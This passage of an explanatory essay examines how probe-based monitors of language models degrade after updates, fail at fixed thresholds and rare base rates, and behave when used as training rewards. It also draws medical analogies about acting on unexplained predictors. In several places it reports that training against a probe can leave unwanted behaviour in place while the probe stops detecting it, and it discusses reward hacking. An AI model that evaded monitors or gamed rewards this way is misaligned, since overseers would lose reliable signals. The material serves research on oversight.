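For example, suppose a model's activation before fine-tuning is h = (c, n), where c is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and n is unrelated to harmfulness. A probe with weights w = (1, 0) gives the score c and separates the two kinds of request perfectly. If fine-tuning swaps the two numbers, the new activation is h′ = (n, c), and the old probe gives the score n, which is no better than guessing. A new probe with weights (0, 1) would be perfect again, because the activation still contains c.

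Training that new probe requires labelled examples, but there is a repair that doesn't. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and looks for a matrix A that turns each new activation back into the old one. One way is to minimize

average of ‖h − A h′‖²

In the example, A swaps the numbers back, so w·(A h′) = c and the old probe works again. The developer needs to know only which old and new activations come from the same prompt, not which prompts are harmful.

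Duan tested this repair on 216 cases. No repair was needed in 105, and the method succeeded in the other 111. Success meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or ending above 0.70, a lenient standard because most probes with large drops had stayed above 0.70 even before repair. The scores are more persuasive, with probes for personal information returning to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Matrices fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching the activations correctly.

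Other kinds of training may destroy more of the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning that rewarded success at coding. An unchanged probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. Refitting thus recovered only about half of the loss, and realigning the activations for the old probe would probably not recover the rest.

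Another approach is to build a probe that depends less on the exact activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each input by how similar its activation is to those of a fixed set of reference inputs. If an update rotates all the activations together, these similarities stay the same. When moved from competition mathematics to school word problems within one model, such probes scored 75.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect, compared with 63.0 for ordinary probes. They had no advantage on average in detecting unsafe content.

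### Monitors that nobody rechecks

A monitor can become unreliable even if its AUROC hardly changes, because its alarms depend on a fixed threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every prompt's score, harmful or harmless, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the monitor now flags about 9% of harmless prompts.

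In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) looked for this in 18 comparisons across 16 public updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update. In one comparison, that rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after the update. When Mistral-7B-Instruct moved from version 0.1 to 0.2, false alarms nearly disappeared, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 comparisons, so none of them would have been a concern under Duan's criteria.

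In the first part of the study, the rate of false alarms at least doubled after the update in eight of nine comparisons. Most of those updates turned a basic text predictor into an assistant, which is a bigger change than a deployed product normally undergoes. In the second part, where most of the models were already assistants, the rate at least doubled after two of nine updates and fell by more than half after one. The two parts also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

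Realigning activations often failed to restore the false-alarm rate, even when the ranking was good. Shire and Kim got better results with a simpler method: they ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. This needs no new labels, and it returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons in the first part.

Someone still has to know that a repair is needed. After an update, a probe keeps producing a score for every prompt, with no sign that the scores now mean something different. An operator who sees fewer alarms could conclude that users are behaving better, when the monitor has stopped catching half of the harmful requests. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization. A developer with many monitors could start with those most likely to fail. Duan's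 method is meant to predict these failures from information available before the update. It found large drops in performance faster than simple averages by type of update and monitor did, but it was not clearly better for a model it had not been trained on.

To recheck a monitor, developers need labelled prompts to test the ranking and harmless ones to test the threshold. Both sets come from the past, so neither can reveal a failure on a new kind of input. For example, rerunning short test prompts after every update would not have revealed that the averaging probe missed 99% of long attacks. Developers also need to have people or a slower classifier label a sample of the prompts users currently send, including some that the monitor did not flag.

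## What goes wrong when a signal drives decisions or training?

Even a monitor that its developer rechecks after every update can do harm, depending on how people use its scores. The mildest use is to flag cases for a person to review, since the person can overrule the score. A system can also act on the score without human review, for example by refusing every request above a threshold or sending each problem to the model most likely to solve it. Mistakes in the score then take effect immediately. The most demanding use is as a reward for training a model. Training reinforces any small change that raises the score, whether or not it improves what the developers care about.

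### Most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

right flags = 0.90 × 100 = 90

wrong flags = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

The monitor raises 10,089 flags, and 90 of them are right, or about one in 112. It also misses ten harmful requests.

The AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it compares pairs of harmful and harmless requests and so doesn't depend on how rare harmful requests are. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, this monitor has an AUROC of about 0.995. For half of its flags to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.009%.

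How much the false positives matter depends on how the flags are used. The monitor greatly helps reviewers, who at three minutes per request would need about 500 hours to review the flags but 50,000 to read every request. A system that refused every flagged request would turn away 111 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. A developer who used the flags as penalties in training would mostly penalize whatever makes harmless requests look harmful.

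A second classifier can help. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, both will flag 81 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones. But if both react to the vocabulary of computer security, for example, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes. When nobody knows what a signal responds to, the only way to find out whether its errors are independent is to test both classifiers on labelled cases.

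### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the popular version as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Several things can go wrong, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates the effects of selecting cases by a proxy from those of acting to change the proxy.

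Suppose a developer cares about a target T, such as the accuracy of an answer, but can cheaply measure only a proxy P, such as a probe's score. Both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The score can then be written as

P = 0.6T + 0.8U

where U stands for everything that affects the score but has nothing to do with the target.

If the developer keeps the 1% of answers with the highest scores, those answers average 2.67 on the score and 0.6 × 2.67, or about 1.6, on the target. Selecting by the target itself would have raised the target average to 2.67, but the proxy is still well worth using. Manheim and Garrabrant call this shortfall regressional, and it occurs with any inexact measure.

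Training changes the answers instead of choosing among existing ones, so it can raise T, U or both:

| How the average score rises by 2.67 | Change in T | Change in U |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the top 1% by score | +1.60 | +2.13 |
| Training that improves only the target | +4.44 | 0 |
| Training that raises only the unrelated part | 0 | +3.33 |

In the last row, the target does not improve. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this with a teacher who alters students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the students anything.

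The score rises by the same amount in every row, so it can't show which has happened. A developer who knew that the probe from the first section responds only to whether a text mentions a recent year could count the years in the model's answers before and after training, and see that the model had stopped giving dates. Without that knowledge, the developer would have to measure the target directly on a sample of new answers, because the correlation of 0.6 describes only answers written before training.

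Selection can fail too. With bell curves, stricter selection keeps helping, and the top 0.1% by score would gain about 2.0 on the target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that as very large errors become more common relative to very high values of the target, stricter selection first becomes useless and then harmful. Suppose a score equals the target exactly, except that a glitch adds 20 to the score of one answer in a thousand. Picking the top 1% still gains about 2.4, but picking the top 0.1% gains nothing because every answer picked has a glitched score. Much of the earlier theory assumed that a proxy's errors are unrelated to the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and find that doing so makes no essential difference when very large errors are rare.

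*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used sparse autoencoder features that correlated with success in a pilot study to score candidate movements for Octo, a model that controls a simulated robot. Picking the highest-scoring candidates raised the scores a great deal, but the robot completed only one of four tasks, the same as when the researchers picked at random. Octo completed all four when it ran normally. Four tasks are too few to show that the selection did harm, but it had no visible benefit.

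The damage can also come late. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared a proxy reward with a "gold" reward that stood in for what people want. As optimization against the proxy continued, the gold reward rose and then fell, a change that a developer watching only the proxy would not see. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not measurably improve the gold reward reached at a given distance from it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that the turning point must depend on how many human comparisons went into the proxy.

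### Why a reward presses so hard

A small flaw in a score can have a large effect in training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about training with a reward r and a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀ · e^(r/β)

where p₀ is the answer's original probability and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose two answers are equally accurate and equally likely at first, but an irrelevant property gives one of them a score 0.2 higher. With β = 0.05, that answer becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the other. The same 0.2 would make little difference to a reviewer who reads both.

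Bhalla and colleagues describe the reward as a single number that combines scores for several properties, some of which developers never meant to reward. One remedy is to subtract the unwanted property's score s from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

where λ sets the size of the correction. To test this and three other remedies, they planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts. Llama-3.1-8B picked up the traits, and the remedies generally reduced them substantially, though not equally well for every trait.

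The researchers knew which traits they had planted, whereas nobody has identified the property to subtract when a signal is unexplained. Bhalla and colleagues also use sparse autoencoder features to list, before training begins, the properties that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. A developer could compare a probe's high-scoring and low-scoring answers in the same way, though this would find only properties that the features represent.

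### Features as Rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on probe scores. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They asked the model for long, detailed answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history, and each answer contained about 64 checkable claims.

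They first had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, find the claims in about 77,000 answers and check them by searching the web. Gemini judged 23% of roughly five million claims to be false or unsupported. The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's activations. All four are small networks, more complex than a weighted sum:

| Probe | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Localization | Which tokens belong to the same claim |
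| Classification | Whether the claim is false |
| Correction | Whether a correction replaces the false claim with a true one |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the part that was false |

During training, Gemma wrote an answer, and the localization and classification probes picked out claims that were probably false. Gemma then had to maintain, correct or retract each claim in a short passage. It made 32 attempts per claim, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The correction or retraction probe supplied the reward, as long as the original Gemma judged the passage readable and specific. The localization and classification probes supplied no reward.

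The researchers computed the rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, which read the text written by the model being trained. If they had used the trained model's own activations, training could have raised the score by changing how the model represents a passage without improving the passage. The frozen copy's activations depend only on the text. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, gives this as the reason for the design. The model could still learn to write text that scores well for the wrong reasons, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might lead to this.

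### Where the 58% comes from

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only part of this comes from a change in the model. These are the averages over three training runs, on 999 test prompts:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, with its corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
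| After also counting the false claims that the corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13 |

The largest part of the 58% reduction comes from inserting corrections into the answer while the model is still writing it. The model then avoids building on earlier mistakes and seems to become more careful. Much of this needs no training. Goodfire reports that inserting the original model's own corrections gave a 24.9% reduction. With the corrections themselves counted too, the reduction for the original model with the monitor was about 31%, more than half of the total. The full 58% also required writing 32 versions of each correction and using the probes to choose one.

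The monitor worked well partly because false claims were so common. When the researchers tested it on the trained model without inserting corrections, it caught 61% of the false claims, and 88% of its flags were right. It wrongly flagged about 1.3 of the 48 other claims in each answer, or 2.6%. The imaginary monitor above had a lower false-alarm rate, 1%, but what it was looking for appeared in only one request in 10,000, while a quarter of the claims here were false.

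Training also taught the model to treat almost every flag as correct. The original model kept about 37% of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged, but the trained model kept almost none. The reward probably caused this, because it favoured good corrections and retractions but gave nothing for maintaining a claim. The 13 points already account for true claims spoiled this way, but the balance would be worse on subjects where the model makes fewer mistakes. If only one claim in 100 were false and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, the model would reconsider 0.6 false claims and spoil 2.6 true ones per 100 claims.

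In about 3% of answers, a bad correction disrupted the text that followed. When the model was asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, it fixed one detail and later wrote that it was not familiar with the case. For the rest of the answer, it alternated between discussing the case and repeating that the case was unfamiliar.

### What the probes saved, and who checked them

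Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,064 in web searches, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the one-time cost of the labels used to train the probes, which comes to roughly $58,000 at the same price per search, assuming one search per request. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a much cheaper reward probe, whose labels cost about $2.43.

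The evaluation counted hallucinations without using the probes' scores, but it was not fully independent, because Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the grades for the final results. If Gemini regularly marked some kind of false claim as true, the probes would learn to do the same, training would reward those claims, and the evaluation would not count them as hallucinations.

Other checks did not depend on the probes, and some did not depend on Gemini either. On ten standard benchmarks, the trained model's scores stayed within about one point of the original's, except for a two-point drop on MMLU. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it had not reduced its errors by making fewer claims. When Gemini compared answers from the two models, it preferred the trained model's in 50.9% of cases, which suggests their general quality had not changed.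 The researchers also checked over 500 of Gemini's judgements by hand with their own web searches, but don't report how often they disagreed.

A worse proxy did much less well. The researchers asked the original Gemma to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10 and compared these ratings with the probes' scores as ways of choosing among attempts:

| Attempts per claim | Resolved when probes choose | Resolved when Gemma's ratings choose |
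|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 32 | 31% | 22% |
| 256 | 34% | 22% |

Using the probes to choose from more attempts kept improving the results, but using Gemma's ratings brought no improvement beyond 32 attempts. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers trained a model on Gemma's ratings, and it hallucinated more than before. They did not repeat that experiment with the final method, but the result fits the pattern in which a proxy that is harmless for choosing among answers does harm as a reward.

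### Does the probe survive the training?

A probe that a developer uses as a training reward may stop being reliable as a monitor. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* describes the worry that optimizing against any interpretability tool eventually makes the tool less useful. Critics want to keep such tools out of training so that they remain an independent test of whether a model is safe. If a tool is used in training and then stops detecting bad behaviour, nobody can tell whether the behaviour has stopped or the tool can no longer detect it.

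The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defends this line of research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* (2026). He argues that all training optimizes some proxy, and that experiments should settle whether activations are a more fragile one. Training also tends to find the easiest solution, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. He also doubts that interpretability tools are yet reliable enough to be the independent test that critics want to protect.

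In the hallucination study, the reward probes still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 attempts, reading activations from either the original model or the trained one. The chosen attempts resolved about 55% of the false claims in both cases.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found that the outcome depends on how the probe's score is used in training. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, which gave toxic replies to about 22% of a set of toxic internet comments. A separate text classifier labeled each reply as toxic or non-toxic.

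In their first method, the model wrote five replies to each comment, and a probe compared them. Training then made the reply with the lowest toxicity score more likely and the one with the highest less likely. In another version, the text classifier did the comparing. In their second method, the model learned to predict the toxic comments themselves, as it might when trained on unfiltered text from the web. The researchers added the probe's toxicity score to the quantity that training was reducing:

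total = prediction error + λ · (probe's estimate of toxicity)

They then tested the probes used in training, two probes kept out of it, and two new ones fitted afterwards:

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, chosen by text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
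| Preferences, chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic text, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic text, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic text, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Training on preferences reduced toxicity and kept the probes informative. The direct penalty reduced toxicity only slightly and lowered the training probe's AUROC from 0.974 to 0.942. Heavier penalties did not reliably reduce toxicity. In an experiment with weights from 1 to 1,000 and three ways of combining ten probes, 32% to 42% of replies were toxic, compared with 40% without a penalty.

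Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on preferences favors keeping the differences that the probe detects. A simpler explanation is that the probe scored those replies before training began, using the original model's activations, much as Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy. The penalty used the activations of the model being trained, so training could lower the penalty directly by changing those activations. Neither explains why the probes did worst when a text classifier chose the replies. That result may be partly chance, since the researchers ran each version once and measured toxicity on 100 replies, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies.

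The damage to a working monitor may also be worse than the drop to 0.942 suggests. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty mainly lowered all the scores without changing their order. A monitor with a fixed threshold would then miss toxic replies that it used to flag, as in the model updates that Shire and Kim studied. New probes recovered most of the accuracy, so the information was still in the activations.

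Toxicity is easy to see in the text, so a developer can tell whether training has worked without using the probe. When the text doesn't reveal a behaviour, the probe may be the only way to measure it, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) confirms that training a model against a probe can make the probe stop detecting unwanted behaviour while that behaviour continues.

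*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) found a similar contrast between rewards and penalties in trying to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. When the researchers used a monitor's score to adjust the reward, hacking stayed near zero in all three runs with each of two monitors. When they used the score as a direct penalty, hacking eventually returned in 10 of 12 runs. The more elaborate of the two monitors that worked for adjusting the reward had no clear advantage over the other, an ordinary linear probe.

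## When is it reasonable to act on a predictor nobody can explain?

Medicine has the longest record of acting on predictors that nobody fully understood. In its best-known failures and near-failures, the predictor was accurate, and the danger came from how people used it.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project still chose logistic regression, which uses the same kind of weighted sum as a linear probe.

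The reason came from another method, which produced readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher than average.

Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, compared with 6% of those with asthma who receive intensive care and 25% of those with asthma who are sent home. The hospital's records contain only asthmatic patients who received intensive care, so a model trained on them learns to predict a 6% risk for asthmatic patients. If the hospital then sends home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, asthmatic patients will be among the first sent home, and a quarter of them will die. Testing the model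 on held-out records can't reveal this problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records also received intensive care.

The researchers could have repaired this fault in the neural network, for example by leaving asthma out of its inputs. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also have survived more often because doctors treated them aggressively. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight that the researchers could change.

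Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on the records of 14,199 patients. It computes

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of inputs

where each x is one fact about the patient, such as age, and each f is a curve that a doctor can inspect and redraw. The curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. In a 2017 conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana wrote that the 1990s network had probably learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-based method had produced no rules about them. If so, repairing the asthma fault alone would have left other patients in danger.

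The readable model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than two less readable methods, at 0.846 and 0.849. This suggests that readability didn't reduce performance, but the comparison used a dataset on which the 1990s network had outperformed logistic regression by only about 0.02. It doesn't show that a readable model would have done as well as a less readable one on the other dataset, where the difference was 0.09.

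Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana's slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) describe the unedited model as good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under existing care. The model needs repair only before doctors use it to decide what care patients receive.

### Race in X-rays

The pneumonia researchers could name the pattern that worried them, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found one that they could not explain. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, a task that radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The AUROCs were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, and performance remained high on chest X-rays from other hospitals.

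The researchers then looked for the cue by testing possible explanations alone and by damaging the images:

| What the model received | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Undamaged chest X-rays | Above 0.95 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Disease labels only | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas dimmed, to hide bone density | 0.945 to 0.960 |
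| X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |

An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports that networks still performed well after the researchers filtered all the large structures out of the images, leaving pictures that the radiologists on the team couldn't recognize as X-rays. The researchers also divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one of them left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91, so no single square was necessary. The information was widespread but uneven, since a network that saw only one square reached 0.87 or 0.88 with a square from the top row, but 0.60 to 0.75 with one from the bottom row.

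Later studies have found parts of an explanation. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, showed that a model can predict race from the number of pixels in each shade of grey, with no information about anatomy. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) points to the settings used to take the image. Equipment can't be the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues' results held for networks trained on images from a single type of machine or a single hospital. The cue may also differ between kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race predictions from ultrasound videos of the heart transferred poorly between hospitals and seemed to depend on known confounders.

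Gichoya and colleagues worried more about how the ability might affect a network that diagnoses disease than about the ability itself. If using race made such a network's diagnoses worse for Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would have no way to notice. They had some reason for concern, because when they froze a network trained only to detect disease and fitted a new last layer to its activations, the new layer predicted whether a patient was Black with an AUROC of 0.86.

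### Do diagnostic networks use race?

That new last layer is a probe, so its success shows that the information can be read from the network, but not that the network uses it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) fitted the same kind of probe to several networks. For identifying Black patients in one collection of X-rays, the AUROC was 0.78 both with a network trained to detect disease and with one trained only on everyday photographs. With a network that had random weights, it was 0.67. The network trained on photographs was not trained on any X-rays, so a probe's success is no evidence that training on disease makes a network represent race.

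Glocker and colleagues also compared error rates. At a threshold where the network wrongly cleared 20% of all patients with an abnormality, it wrongly cleared 23% of the Black patients among them. That figure fell to 20% after they resampled the test patients so that racial groups matched in age and disease rates, which suggests that the difference came from the mix of patients. But even after resampling, the network detected fluid around the lungs in 72% of affected Black patients and 78% of affected White patients, compared with 71% and 77% before. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race, but could not rule it out.

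In a larger study, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the information and measured the effect. They took activations from six networks for about 230,000 X-rays and subtracted the part that a weighted sum could use to predict a given patient characteristic. They then fitted new classifiers for ten findings, such as pneumonia.

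| Characteristic | AUROC of a probe for it | Average loss in AUROC for the findings after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three characteristics to read, yet removing it reduced performance twelve times as much as removing race. The effect of removing a characteristic depended more on how strongly it was associated with the findings in the patients' records than on how readable it was. The AUROC for findings still differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069, far more than removing race changed it. Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish whether race is readable, whether a classifier depends on it, and whether the classifier works equally well for everyone. However, their method covers only linear use, and a small nonlinear network could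 still predict race with an AUROC of 0.91 after the removal.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, conclude instead that networks use demographic information as a shortcut. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the task and the training method. Networks whose activations revealed more about patients' age, race or sex tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the examples they report. But this compares different networks, so something else in the training could have increased both the demographic information and the differences in error rates. In Kim and colleagues' study, one of the two networks that depended most on race had the smallest racial gap.

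Yang and colleagues' more practical finding is that networks that were fairer at one hospital were often no fairer at another, although the more accurate networks remained more accurate. Several training methods reduced the differences in error rates at the original hospital, in Boston, with little loss of accuracy. But in 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, networks that were fairer there tended to be less fair on X-rays from elsewhere. In three more, the relation was positive but weak. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers, advises hospitals to train models on their own patients if they have enough data.

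A hospital can carry out these checks without knowing the cue for race. It only has to know which patients belong to which group, and then it can count the errors in each. It has this information because people already suspected that race might matter and recorded it. It could not compare error rates for a property that nobody had thought of.

### Drugs that suppressed a predictor of death

A predictor can also mislead people who think they understand it. After a heart attack, some patients have irregular beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) notes that these beats predict death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. They reasoned, plausibly, that since severe disturbances of the heart's rhythm can kill, suppressing the milder ones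 might save lives.

A pilot study with 500 patients compared four drugs with a placebo. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a registry entry, describes the pilot's results as encouraging but notes that the pilot was too small to show an effect on deaths. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 100 patients. At the death rates that the main trial later found, about eight patients would have died in a group taking a harmful drug and three or four in the placebo group. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

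The main trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, began enrolling patients in 1987. It included only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had been able to suppress, and assigned them at random to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

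| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

Patients on the drugs were 2.4 times as likely to die, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. They were also more likely to die from disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent. The researchers stopped this part of the trial in 1989. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they continued with a third drug, moricizine, and tried to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) advises against any treatment designed solely to suppress mild arrhythmias after a heart attack.

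This is a harmful example of Goodhart's law. The irregular beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but that did not establish that suppressing them would save lives. Similarly, when a developer steers a language model along a direction that predicts wrong answers, a lower probe score afterwards does not establish that the model gives fewer wrong answers, so the developer still has to count them.

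### Is validation enough without an explanation?

Some writers on medical ethics argue that doctors are right to use what they can't explain, as long as it has been shown to work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium stabilizes mood is still uncertain. An experienced doctor's judgement can also be as hard to inspect as a neural network.

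These writers add that explanations have a poor record in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than other breast cancer operations, because they believed it made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene to try to prevent it, but they developed cancer and died more often than people who did not take it. On this view, a rule that AI systems in medicine must be explainable would sometimes make doctors use a less accurate system, and more patients would die as a result.

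Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such a sacrifice is rarely necessary. When the inputs are meaningful measurements, readable models are often as accurate as complex ones. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but is no more accurate than three simple rules based on age and the number of past crimes. The extra inputs also bring extra mistakes. If people mistype each entry 1% of the time, the share of forms with at least one error is

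1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

Being able to read a model can also help people improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other. The larger gains came from reading the models to find faults in the data, then correcting those faults.

Rudin also rejects keeping a complex model and adding a separate explanation. If the explanation always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. If it matches 90% of the time, nobody knows which tenth of cases it gets wrong. Rudin accepts unreadable models in research, for example to find out how accurate a prediction could be. Rudin also allows that some high-stakes decision might require one, but has not come across such a case.

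The pneumonia case supports Rudin, but reading the model exposed the asthma pattern only because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. A misleading pattern in an unfamiliar blood test might have looked reasonable. X-rays are a harder case for Rudin because a pixel is not a meaningful measurement and there is no readable list of inputs to edit. Rudin argues that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but the failed search for the race cue suggests that such a model could still leave much unexplained.

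The heart trial supports the other side, because doctors could explain why the drugs should work, and only the trial revealed that they were killing patients. But Yang and colleagues' results show that validation has limits too, since a network that passes a fairness test at one hospital can fail it at another.

The comparison with aspirin and lithium also leaves something out. A drug trial tests an action, because some patients take the drug and others do not. Testing a predictor on past cases tests only a prediction. For the pneumonia model, the two quantities are

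P(death | score, usual care)

P(death | score, care chosen by the score)

A high AUROC on hospital records is evidence about the first, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model needs the second. For asthmatic patients in the example above, the first is 6% and the second is 25%. To have the kind of evidence that supports aspirin, the model would need a trial in which some hospitals, chosen at random, act on its scores and others do not.

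Such a trial could have exposed the asthma problem without anyone understanding the network, but patients would have died in the process. The 1990s researchers were choosing a model for a planned clinical trial when they rejected the network. An explanation let them find a danger before any patient was exposed to it, which later validation can't do.

### Testing the action instead of the prediction

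Software developers can run such trials far more easily than doctors can. To test the probe that predicts wrong answers, a developer could randomly send half of all questions to a system that uses the probe to pass doubtful cases to a stronger model, and the other half to the same system without the probe. Comparing wrong answers and costs between the two halves would directly test the effect of acting on the probe, even if nobody knows what it responds to. A third group, in which the system passes on the same number of questions but chooses them by output confidence, would show whether the probe is more useful than output confidence. The result would apply only to that version of the model and that mixture of questions, so the developer would need to run another trial after an update or for a new group of users.

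Trials are much less useful for rare harms. If a system causes no harm in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of harm is below roughly 3/n. After 3,000 cases without harm, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million harmless cases, each of which someone would have to check. When a single failure could be catastrophic, it is not acceptable to test a system by waiting to see whether one occurs.

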